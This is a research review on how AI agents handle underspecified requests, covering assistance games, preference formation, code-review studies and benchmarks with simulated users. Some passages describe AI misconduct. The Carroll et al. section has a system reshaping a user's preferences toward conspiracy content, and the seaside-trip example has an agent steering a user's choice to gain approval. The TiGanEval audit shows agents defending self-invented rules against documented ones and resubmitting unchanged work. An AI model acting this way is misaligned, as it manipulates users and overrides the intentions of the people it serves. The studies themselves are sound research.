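Once the human's behavior is fixed, the robot's side of an assistance game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of an agent that can't see the whole situation. The agent keeps a belief about the hidden part and chooses actions both for their effects and for what they reveal. Researchers applied POMDPs to human teaching well before language-model agents. Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, proposed treating every signal from a human teacher as an observation about what the agent should learn. In *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP* (2012), a robot announced that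 it knew the task once one task's probability exceeded 0.98. It was right in every trial but took longer than a robot controlled by a person.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the framework to test language models. The hidden state contains the full task and the user's current intent, which records how much of the task the user has revealed or refined. The assistant sees only the conversation. At each turn it writes a message and may also commit to starting the task, which ends the exchange. A simulated user might begin with "I need something to keep him busy" when the hidden task is to buy a particular toy excavator.

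After every turn, the researchers ask the assistant in a separate thread to rank 15 candidate tasks. If the model also gives confidence scores, they can distinguish confident errors from uncertain ones. The reward is 1.5 times the final rank of the true task, scaled from 0 for last place to 1 for first, minus 0.02 for each turn. Moving the true task up one place therefore offsets the penalty for about five more turns.

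In this setup the user's account becomes more detailed, but the underlying task never changes. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, let the task itself change. They write the intent at turn t as

I(t) = (f, C, C_rev, y)

where f is what the user wants done, C is the list of details, C_rev is the part of the list the user has revealed, and y is the correct answer. In their restaurant example, the user asks for somewhere to eat in New York and then adds that they are vegan, which reveals a detail that was already in C. Changing New York to Brooklyn revises a detail. Going on to book a table switches the function f but keeps some of the details.

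A Bayesian agent has to treat these messages differently. If it assumes a fixed objective, it will take "New York" and "Brooklyn" as evidence about the same wish and try to find one objective that explains both. To follow a change of mind, it has to allow for the chance that the objective changed between the two messages, which lets the later one outweigh the earlier. Tack and colleagues found that models usually lose accuracy when the intent evolves, and that switches cause the most trouble.

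Both frameworks work best for requirements the user has but hasn't expressed, because the simulated user always has a definite answer for the assistant to discover. A person who hasn't yet decided how yellow is too yellow has no such answer. Tack and colleagues also schedule the changes they study in advance, so nothing the agent does can affect what the user comes to want.

### Asking, drafting or acting at once

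A belief about the objective also helps an agent decide whether to ask a question. In a simple example made up for this report, a request has two readings, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A correct result is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the agent acts on the more likely reading without asking, the expected value is 0.6.

A question costs 0.1, and the user is able to answer it with probability q. If they answer, the agent gets the task right. Otherwise it falls back on the likelier reading. The expected value of asking is

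q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 + 0.4q

A draft reduces the payoff by 0.2 but lets the user judge whether the agent chose the right reading. If the user always judges correctly, the draft is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

| Choice | User can always answer | User can answer half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ask one question | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Show a draft | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Asking beats drafting when 0.5 + 0.4q is greater than 0.8, or when q is above 0.75. Below q = 0.25, asking is worse than acting at once. If the agent can also make a draft after an unanswered question, asking first is worth 0.7 + 0.2q, which beats going straight to a draft when q is above 0.5.

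For an unexpressed requirement, q is close to 1, so a question is usually the better choice. For an unformed requirement, q may be low even though the user can judge a draft well. For an unknown requirement, both a question and a draft can fail. A shopkeeper who tries the retry module and sees a confirmation, for example, may approve it without noticing the second charge. If the user judges the draft correctly with probability r, the draft is worth r − 0.2, which is better than acting at once only when r exceeds 0.8.

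Higher stakes favor the draft in this example. If a wrong result is worth −1 instead of 0, acting at once is worth only 0.2 and asking is worth 0.1 + 0.8q. Asking now beats the draft only if the question succeeds more than 87.5% of the time, because an agent that gets no answer still has to guess, and a wrong guess does more harm. This assumes that the draft does no harm, which is true of a paint sample but not of a module that is already charging customers.

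Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a similar calculation into an agent. Their method, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game. A language model proposes a handful of possible intents and scores how well each one fits the conversation. The agent then simulates the user's likely replies and estimates two values:

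- The value of asking is the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the cost to the user of reading the question and answering it.
- The value of acting is the expected value of the result now, plus the expected value of trying again after a correction, minus the cost of the correction.

The agent asks a question only if asking has a higher value than acting. This differs from asking whichever question would reduce uncertainty the most, because some answers are informative but wouldn't change what the agent does. If the agent's action ends the conversation, the value of acting no longer includes the benefit of later corrections.

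Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions with a simulated user. In a comparison using a small language model, they let the user correct answers. REVOIR then asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more. An agent that expects corrections can therefore be right to ask less, if its first attempt is easy to reverse. But REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead, so it can undervalue a question that helps only after several exchanges. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work.

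### Objectives missing from the list

Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses the agent considers. An objective with a prior of zero stays at zero no matter how many corrections arrive, and the agent may become confident in a wrong objective. Suppose a user rejects a report because its figures are wrong, but the agent considers only the possibilities that it is too long or too informal. If each vague rejection is three times as probable under "too long" as under "too informal", four rejections raise the agent's confidence in the wrong explanation "too long" from 50% to almost 99%.

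Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that inverse reward design can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. Planning for the worst case protects against a danger only if at least one hypothesis gives it a low reward. Dai and colleagues always include the true task among their 15 candidates, so their results can't show how an agent would cope without it.

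REVOIR partly addresses this problem, because a language model can propose new intents after every message and drop old ones. This works better than a fixed list, especially for ordinary requirements that are common in the model's training text. It helps much less when a requirement depends on payment logs that the agent hasn't read. An agent could also reserve some probability for "none of these" and look for new evidence when every hypothesis explains the user's messages badly, but it would still have to know where to look.

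### Mistakes about how people communicate

The likelihood in Bayes' rule is an assumption about human behavior, and the update is only as good as that assumption. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that in an assistance game the robot's updated belief depends on the human's entire strategy, including what they would have done with a different objective, not just on the action the robot saw.

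An agent's assumption about how often users notice mistakes matters most when the user doesn't object. Suppose an agent thinks its draft has a 60% chance of being right and the user accepts it without comment. If the agent assumes that users notice 90% of wrong drafts and never reject a right one, its confidence rises to about 94%. If users notice only 20% of wrong drafts, its confidence should rise to only about 65%, so an agent that assumes 90% would stop checking too early.

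Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem by varying how close to optimal the robot expected the human's behavior to be. Performance was best at an intermediate setting. A robot that expected random behavior learned nothing, and one that expected perfect behavior couldn't distinguish between the many objectives that would lead to the same perfect route. The researchers also noted that people have reason to depart from whatever behavior the robot expects, as the human with the staples did, so a model of the user can become outdated as the user gets to know the system.

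One reply is to have the agent learn how reliable the person is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models each human's tastes and the errors they make in acting on them, so the agent can conclude that a particular user skims drafts. But the paper assumes that the human and the agent both know the general distribution of tastes and errors, and a mistake in that distribution would still mislead the agent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took a more practical approach, giving their agent a different model of the user from the one that generated the replies. They also tried an inattentive user, and reported that the method was reasonably robust. Both users were still language models, which may share habits that people lack.

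### Wants that change during the exchange

The original assistance games assume that θ stays fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object that people's preferences change and that an AI system can influence the change. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Better inference can't settle what the assistant should do, because the assistant may know exactly what Alice wanted then and what she wants now.

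To model this, they assume each action can change both the world and the person's way of judging outcomes, again called θ. Each value of θ has its own reward function. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single strategy is best according to every θ the person could come to have.

Bob's case shows how a system can exploit this. At first Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him one scores −100. Seeing it changes him, and each later one scores +100. A system that adds up Bob's judgments as he makes them has a positive total after three steps, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist against his original wishes. Judging everything by his initial preferences would protect him here. But if Bob already believes the theories when the system first learns his preferences, a system following the same rule would keep him that way, even if he later changes his mind.

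Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
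| Natural shifts | The person's as they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping the person develop better preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave little for the system to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Can still favor clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person chosen as correct | Somebody has to make that choice |
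| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | May allow only inaction |

The last objective, their own partial reply, permits a strategy only if every possible version of the person would consider that strategy at least as good as the system doing nothing. This rules out the influence on Bob. It would also rule out piano lessons for a child who hates them now but would be grateful later, if the child's two views conflicted as sharply as Bob's do. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome, so we may not be able to tell from the numbers alone which objective is right.

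For many delegated tasks the conflict is mild or absent. Someone who hasn't yet seen any paint samples would probably be happy to let their later self choose the color. The objection is stronger when the agent's own drafts shape the preference. Suppose a user asks for a quiet week by the sea, and the agent returns an attractive plan for a city break that is easier to book. The user comes to like the plan and approves it. The agent has done well if judged by final approval, and the user may even agree. But training an agent to win approval would give it an incentive to steer other users the same way, including those who would have been happier by the sea.

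## Studies of how people find out what they want by seeing results

An agent that treats an instruction as evidence of a person's objective assumes that the objective already exists. Research on choice and on design suggests that people often form part of it only while they compare options or look at a first attempt.

### Preferences formed during choice

In experiments that began around 1970, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet, but when asked for the lowest price they would accept to sell each bet, they named a higher price for the riskier one. Someone with a fixed ranking of the two bets wouldn't do this. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded that people often build a preference while answering, and that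 the form of the question affects it. Naming a price, for example, draws attention to the sums of money, so the larger prize counts for more.

These requirements are less formed than the decorator's paint color, since someone who looks at paint samples may already have a stable taste that the samples bring out. The people asked about the bets gave two incompatible answers, and neither is more likely to be what they had wanted all along. Similarly, a user might end up with a different favorite if an agent asks them to pick one of three plans than if it asks them to score each one. But small gambles are unfamiliar, and people probably have firmer preferences about things they buy every week.

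Design researchers noticed something similar in longer tasks. Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) describes an architecture teacher helping a student who can't fit a school onto a sloping site. The teacher sketches a layout, sees effects he hadn't planned, and changes his aims in response to some of them. Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross (2001) studied nine experienced industrial designers who thought aloud while designing a litter system for trains. The designers' understanding of the problem developed along with their ideas for solving it, so they kept redefining the task.

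This is also evidence of unformed requirements, but it comes from a few professionals whose job includes working out what the problem is. They also drew the sketches themselves, whereas a person who delegates a task sees a result without having made any of the choices behind it.

### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine people judging a language model's work. All nine had experience building products on such models. The researchers supplied outputs for 100 tweets and the prompt behind them, which told GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known entities from a tweet, describe each in a sentence and leave out hashtags.

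Participants had to produce a set of automatic checks for these outputs. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, prompted them to mark some outputs as good or bad, and then chose the checks that best matched those marks. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted the ones they had. Two participants first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. Participants also interpreted the rule against hashtags differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike in the output at all, while another wanted Nike listed without the # sign. EvalGen gave both participants the same check, which only looked for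 the # sign.

People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out the criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Most of the changes in criteria seem to reflect unformed requirements. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The researchers also found unexpressed requirements, which participants held but hadn't explained to the tool.

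Nine sessions, nearly all on the same task, can't establish the researchers' conclusion that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. Every participant looked over the outputs before starting, and no comparison group wrote criteria without seeing any. The researchers also supplied the task, so participants had little reason to have already thought about tweets that mention Nike. People checking their own product might start with firmer views.

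GPT-4 wrote EvalGen's suggested criteria from the prompt, and eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that the criteria matched what they wanted. This suggests that a good list, as well as outputs, can help people recognize requirements they would have struggled to write down. However, the participants had already skimmed the outputs, which may have helped, and a plausible list may also persuade people to want what is on it.

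The two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realized that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to fit what the model was producing. One participant also twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks, so the marks did not always reflect what participants thought of the outputs.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for steering automatic scoring, builds on the idea of criteria drift. It accepts that users discover criteria by looking at outputs, but adds that scoring also requires comparing them. Users have to see what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from outputs with a different score, which they can't do with a single draft.

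Standards can also change over a longer period. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) collected human ratings of research ideas in two waves and tuned an idea-generating system to the first wave. It then used a set of control ideas to estimate how far the raters' standards had moved, so that this wouldn't be mistaken for a change in the quality of the ideas. The raters' requirements were unformed or at least unstable. But the shift doesn't show that seeing outputs changed their standards, because raters may also change their minds as time passes.

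### Why results are hard to imagine

If people could picture the result well enough, they could discover many of their objections before the agent started work. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is difficult. The paper is theoretical and draws on earlier research in psychology and interface design. Its main example is a user who asks a language model to "Write a toast for Taylor" without mentioning that Taylor is a close friend who is retiring and likes golf.

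They divide the difficulty into three gaps:

- The capability gap arises when users haven't worked out how the task should be done. Cutting two pages to one, for example, involves many decisions about what to keep. People who write the summary themselves make those decisions along the way, but people who delegate it may never notice them.
- The instruction gap arises when users have an intention but can't find words that will make the model carry it out.
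- The intentionality gap appears when users read the result. They went straight from a goal to a finished text, so they may have no clear idea of what it should contain and little to compare it with.

The instruction gap is about requirements people have but don't express, while the other two gaps are mostly about requirements they haven't formed yet. The intentionality gap is also a reason to doubt that a draft will reveal what is missing. Someone who never thought about Taylor's retirement party before reading the toast may find a generic toast good enough. Subramonyam and colleagues add that people tend to get attached to the first solution they see and make small improvements to it, when a very different one might have been better. They expect this to be worse for users whose intentions are less developed.

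In an early study, artists had to draw a still life. Those who handled and rearranged the objects before drawing produced work that experts judged more original. This suggests that people work out some requirements better before they have a draft to react to. However, the artists chose how much to explore, so the better artists may simply have explored more.

Language models have improved a great deal since the paper appeared, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the gulf of envisioning as a core challenge in designing them. Better models may narrow the instruction gap because they need less careful wording, but they can only suggest an intention to a user who hasn't formed one.

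Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations in Space*, offer some evidence from experienced users. Before designing a new chat interface, they studied eight people who used language models intensively at work. Many of the eight couldn't say what they wanted from an interface until the researchers prompted them to reflect on it. The study doesn't show whether these people had unexpressed requirements or hadn't yet formed them. It also doesn't show which activity helped, because participants walked through their usual work, sketched an ideal tool and reacted to early designs. Finally, the study concerned the design of chat software, not the quality of a result.

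The same study shows why users may not send a correction when they see a gap between an output and what they want. Six of the eight were frustrated that they had to accept an output as it was or regenerate all of it. Seven said they edited outputs by hand instead of asking for a revision. One was afraid to request changes to an output that was 90% right, in case the model spoiled the parts that already worked. An agent that took these users' silence as approval would often be wrong.

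### Code that passes tests but fails review

It is unsurprising that people's criteria for a tweet summary change, because there is no agreed standard of quality for one. Shifting criteria would be more surprising in software, where automated tests check part of what a change to the code must do. In an open-source project, a contributor proposes a change in a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. Besides considering whether the code works, maintainers judge how well the change fits the project's conventions, design and architecture, according to *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026).

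METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, examined in a small study whether code that passes tests is also ready to merge. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. On average, its code passed the original developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and found that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

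| Problem found in review | 11 that failed the tests | 4 that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a pull request that had passed the tests. The original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. METR describes its time estimates as very rough, and its own researchers reviewed the pull requests, rather than the projects' maintainers.

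One of the tasks shows how much even a precise request can leave open. The task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text while treating an emoji as a single character. The request specified the function's name and arguments and included a link to a related part of the library. The human's solution was short and didn't check input types. The agent added three such checks and wrote a separate helper function to find where each character ends. The request didn't specify whether either addition was wanted.

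For a second, larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with automated tests. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from five models. Most of these pull requests had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers which pull requests came from a person and which from a model.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled its results so that 68% counted as 100%. An agent whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The main reason they gave for each rejection was that the change didn't properly solve the problem, that it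 broke other code, or that its quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

Only some of these rejections are evidence of a specification gap. If a change doesn't solve the problem in the issue, the agent failed to follow the instruction, and the tests were too weak to catch it. Rejections for code quality are the best evidence of unexpressed requirements, because the maintainers recognized the problem when they saw the code, and the issue usually wouldn't mention it. A change that breaks other code may point to an unknown requirement if the person who wrote the issue didn't realize the two pieces of code were connected, but METR's categories don't record what that person knew.

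Some of these standards may already have been written down. METR described the two projects in its first study as highly structured and well documented, and judged that the issues needed no private knowledge. An agent could have learned many of the conventions from the project's files, just as it could have learned about the duplicate charges from the payment logs. METR had also told the agent in that study to test its work, so some of the missing tests may be failures to follow that instruction. In the second study, maintainers ignored missing tests.

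The maintainers also rejected almost a third of human-written changes that the same projects had once accepted, yet they rated about 85% of those changes as at least 80% of the way to being ready. METR sees this as a sign that the last step depends partly on the individual maintainer. Some objections may therefore reflect one reviewer's taste or standards that have since changed, and even a complete description of the project's rules would not have prevented them.

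The agents had one attempt each, so neither study shows whether corrections would have closed the gap. METR thinks better prompting could likely solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the second study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR notes that later models might do better.

Studies of real pull requests offer mixed evidence about why maintainers reject them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes research by Watanabe and colleagues on changes that developers made with Claude Code. When maintainers explained a rejection, the reason usually concerned the project's context. But *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests from several agents and found no identifiable reason for 33.1% of them. Another 35.7% showed signs of technical failure, and 31.2% had causes such as duplication or inactivity. The number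 of rejections is therefore a poor measure of how often an agent missed an unstated standard.

### Discovered wants and suggested wants

Someone who changes their mind on seeing a draft may have discovered what they wanted, or the draft may have given them the idea. The difference affects how an interface should respond, but designers of AI systems have to guess which is happening. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems for open-ended work, such as writing, coding and design, to find out what the designers assumed. For incomplete requests, its classification distinguishes three cases, which a request for a party invitation can illustrate.

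The user may not care which typeface the system chooses, as long as it is readable. Ram and colleagues call such a detail underconstrained. The system can fill it with a sensible default, and there is no specification gap because any reasonable choice will satisfy the user. The user may also have a particular photograph in mind but not have mentioned it. This is underexpressed intent, or an unexpressed requirement, and the system can recover it by asking or by offering a guess for the user to confirm. Finally, the user may not yet know what mood the invitation should have, but would like some versions and reject others. Ram and colleagues call this indeterminate intent, which corresponds to an unformed requirement. Systems built for it generate candidates or ask exploratory questions, and the user forms a preference by responding.

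The same correction can call for different responses in the last two cases. A system that assumes underexpressed intent treats a correction as evidence that it misjudged what the user already wanted. If the user was still deciding, the correction may be only a passing reaction to one version, and the system will wrongly treat it as a lasting preference.

None of the three categories fits an unknown requirement well. If the user gives the wrong date because they misread the venue's booking, they have expressed a definite intention, but carrying it out would do harm. This omission is natural in a review of creative tools, where the user's own judgment usually settles what counts as success, but it means the classification covers the checkout task poorly.

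Ram and colleagues classified the assumptions built into each system, because papers about a system can't show what its users were thinking. Their review is therefore evidence about designers, not about how often people have each kind of gap. They sampled papers from eleven human-computer interaction publication venues. After an initial period of double-checking, a single researcher classified each remaining paper.

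They also found that systems rarely track which parts of an intent came from the user and which from the system, and almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment. Without that information, a later reader can't tell how the user who asked for a quiet week by the sea came to approve a city break. This uncertainty also affects methods such as DiscoverLLM, which trains models to help users work out what they want.

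An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving people the same task and randomly assigning them different first drafts. If people who see a formal toast and people who see a funny one ask for similar changes, the drafts probably brought out something they already cared about. If each group comes to prefer the style it saw first, the drafts probably created the preference. Shankar and colleagues didn't randomly assign first outputs, and METR asked its maintainers to judge finished code, not to explain how their standards had formed. Slovic's work suggests that the answer will vary with the task, and that first drafts will influence preferences more where people have little experience to draw on.

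## Experiments with simulated users

Studies of real people can rarely measure how much an instruction left out, because nobody has a complete list of what the person wanted. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the list of requirements themselves, leaving some out of the instruction, and having a language model play the user. An agent works from the incomplete instruction and submits a result, the simulated user responds, and the agent tries again. In a separate run, the same agent attempts the task with every requirement stated.

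The baseline is a separate run in which the agent knows every requirement. Suppose an agent completes 80% of a set of tasks in that run, but only 20% on its first attempt from incomplete instructions. The missing information lowers its completion rate by 60 percentage points. If it reaches 50% after several rounds of correction, the corrections have recovered half of that loss.

Because the researchers fix the list in advance, these experiments test unexpressed and unknown requirements, but not unformed ones.

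### A user who sees only the consequences

TiGanEval, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues illustrate with the checkout example, tests what happens when the user doesn't know what is missing. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, which include machine learning experiments and studies of devices. Each task has five requirements that a program can check. The user's opening message covers none of them in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. An agent can find the rest in the project, for example by replaying records of past runs.

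A program checks each submission in private. If a requirement fails, the simulated user receives a short description of one problem that someone using the work would notice, such as a double charge, and writes a message about it. Under its prompt, the simulated user may not list requirements it hasn't seen fail, or suggest a cause unless its account of the project already contains one. Neither the simulated user nor the agent sees the score.

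Each model worked under three conditions:

- In the full condition, the instruction states all five requirements and the agent submits once.
- In the partial condition, the instruction is incomplete and the agent may submit up to four times. Its prompt tells it to treat the user's messages as evidence and to investigate the project.
- In the literal condition, the agent gets the same incomplete instruction and up to four submissions, but its prompt tells it to do only what the user explicitly asks.

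For the eight frontier models in the study, the table gives the share of tasks in which the agent met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, fourth submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, fourth submission | Full, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 14.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 6.3% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 7.8% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
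| Kimi-K3 | 23.4% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 37.5% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39.1% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 20.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

On the first submission, each model did 53 to 67 percentage points worse with the partial instruction than with the full one. By the fourth, GLM-5.3-Flash had made up about 30% of this gap and Kimi-K3 about 71%, with the other models in between. This comparison favors correction, because the agents with the full instruction had only one attempt and so no chance to fix ordinary bugs.

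The rules of the experiment explain part of the remaining gap. An agent has four submissions, so it can act on only three complaints, each about one violated requirement. An agent that fixed every reported problem but found no others would still miss one requirement in half of the tasks and two in another 39%. More rounds might have closed more of the gap.

But across the frontier models, agents fixed only 45% of the reported requirements by the next submission and another 15% one submission later. In 84% of the remaining cases, the same model had met the requirement when the full instruction stated it, so lack of skill explains few of these failures. After the first submission, no frontier model met more than 17.6% of its outstanding requirements before the user reported a problem with them.

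On the first submission, agents that treated the instruction as evidence met between 15.7 and 34.1 percentage points more of the requirements than agents that followed it literally. With five requirements per task, that is about 0.8 to 1.7 extra requirements. Agents can therefore find some specification gaps before the user sees any work, although intermediate outputs exposed many requirements that the agents had missed. Agents in the literal condition also had instructions to leave unrelated defects alone, even if fixing them would improve the project. Few people would give such an instruction, so the advantage over an agent with an ordinary prompt may be smaller.

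After four submissions, the frontier models met 87% as many requirements in the software tasks as they did with full instructions, but only 57% as many in the research tasks. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that code that breaks an unstated rule often produces a visible error when the agent runs it. But a study with a missing control or too narrow a range of measurements runs without any error, so the agent has to notice the problem by reading the records.

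### From a complaint to a rule

A complaint usually describes only one of the cases that the underlying requirement covers. In one TiGanEval task, a program collects data from websites over a limited pool of network connections. The user reports that the program didn't return a connection to the pool, so the pool could run out and leave later sites unchecked. The program must actually close each connection exactly once, whether it finishes reading, fails or stops halfway. It must also never read from a closed connection, and must raise an error if something tries to read a used-up response again. An agent that repairs and tests only the reported case will wrongly conclude that it has finished.

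Liu and colleagues call this the most common failure when agents respond to complaints. But when they audited 100 failed attempts under the partial instruction and assigned one main cause to each, it ranked fourth.

| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent makes up its own rule and defends it against the one the project documents | 25% |
| The agent breaks down, for example by repeating the same call or running out of room for text | 24% |
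| A replay that the agent ran reveals the violation, but the agent never fixes it | 21% |
| The agent repairs the reported case and misses the rule | 11% |
| The agent follows the user's mistaken belief although the records contradict it | 10% |
| The agent never runs the experiment that would settle the question | 5% |
| A repair breaks something that had worked | 4% |

In 46% of the failures, the agent stuck to its own rule or left a violation in place after its own replay revealed it. A clearer complaint might not have helped much in those cases. The audit includes the small models, which account for many of the failures, and failures with the same label can have different causes.

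One task shows how differently two agents can use the same kind of complaint. The user, Marek, wants a nightly check of his company's services, with a morning list of changes and a compliance figure for his Monday meeting. He explains that settings reported in a different order don't count as a change, and neither does a setting that goes unreported for a night. He doesn't say when findings from different nights belong in one record, how a record closes, how to calculate the compliance figure, or what should disappear when someone deletes a baseline (the saved settings the check compares against).

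GPT-5.6-Luna's first submission met only the stated requirement. Marek complained that a single continuing problem had several open records. Luna went back to the project's records and adopted the project's rule for identifying a problem. The change also corrected how records close and reopen, which none of his messages had mentioned. After he complained about a wrong total and data left over from a deleted baseline, Luna's fourth submission met all five requirements.

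GPT-5.6-Sol initially met two requirements. It removed the first symptom Marek reported, but another symptom of the same unmet requirement appeared in the next review. Sol checked its work against its own interpretation, resubmitted it unchanged twice, and finished with the same two requirements met. Luna had completed the task in one submission when all the requirements were stated at the start.

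Planning first didn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues gave three models a separate planning phase, in which they could read files, run experiments and question the user but couldn't edit anything. Luna still completed 3.1% of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 completed three fewer of the 64 tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash two fewer. The share of requirements met rose by 4.3 percentage points for Luna but fell by 13.5 for Kimi-K3 and 11.3 for DeepSeek. The agents often stopped investigating too early and then carried out an incomplete plan. But the simulated user never reviewed the plans, so we can't tell whether showing them to a person would have helped.

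### Feedback that states the requirement

Corrections work much better when they come close to stating what is missing. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 50 websites from vague requests, such as a shop with a product list, a shopping cart and user accounts. The agents never saw the detailed specification behind each request, which might, for example, forbid orders for out-of-stock products. After each round, a second agent tested the site in a browser, and a language model turned the failed tests into feedback.

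This feedback can state exactly what failed, such as a price that stays the same when a shopper selects another version of a product. It can also cover several failures at once, whereas TiGanEval's user reports one. But it leaves out tests that depend on something still broken, so that the agent can concentrate on the underlying problem first.

Wang, Sun and colleagues tested six models, comparing three rounds on the vague request with one round on the full specification. In the first round, the models scored 9 to 18 points lower with the vague request than with the full specification, measured by a weighted share of tests passed. By the third round, every model scored 8.7 to 26.6 points higher than it had with the full specification. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, scored 68.1% with the full specification. With the vague request, it scored 55.7% in the first round, 82.4% in the second and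 89.4% in the third. When the researchers ran it for eight rounds, it passed every test on every site.

This is the best result for repeated correction among these experiments, but only one model had eight rounds. Agents given the full specification also had just one attempt, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of learning a missing requirement from that of fixing a bug. A fairer test would have given both versions three rounds. Even after three rounds, the best agent completed only 52% of the sites, though it passed about 90% of the weighted tests.

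The first-round loss was also smaller than in TiGanEval, where the share of requirements met fell by 23 to 43 percentage points. One likely reason is that shops, charts and booking pages follow conventions that models learned in training, while many of TiGanEval's requirements are specific to one project.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result, even though its simulated user knows the requirements and eventually states most of them. It uses 75 coding tasks from three existing benchmarks, with most of each description hidden. The simulated user behaves like a demanding senior developer who writes short messages, inspects the agent's files and adds exact requirements one at a time. The final code counts as correct if it passes the original tests.

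| Model | Tasks solved with everything stated at once | Tasks solved with requirements added during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks, and each attempt cost more than twice as much. Missing information explains little of this. The researchers broke each task into smaller goals and had a language model judge how many the agent had addressed. By the end, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed more than 90% of the goals on average, yet their code usually failed the tests.

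An audit of 287 failed attempts found two main causes, each accounting for about a third of the problems. The agent made technical mistakes in carrying out a requirement it had understood, or it forgot a requirement the user had stated earlier. In about 14% of the problems, the agent misunderstood something or made a bad assumption. In about 12%, the simulated user had never mentioned a necessary requirement, which is a fault in the experiment rather than in the agent.

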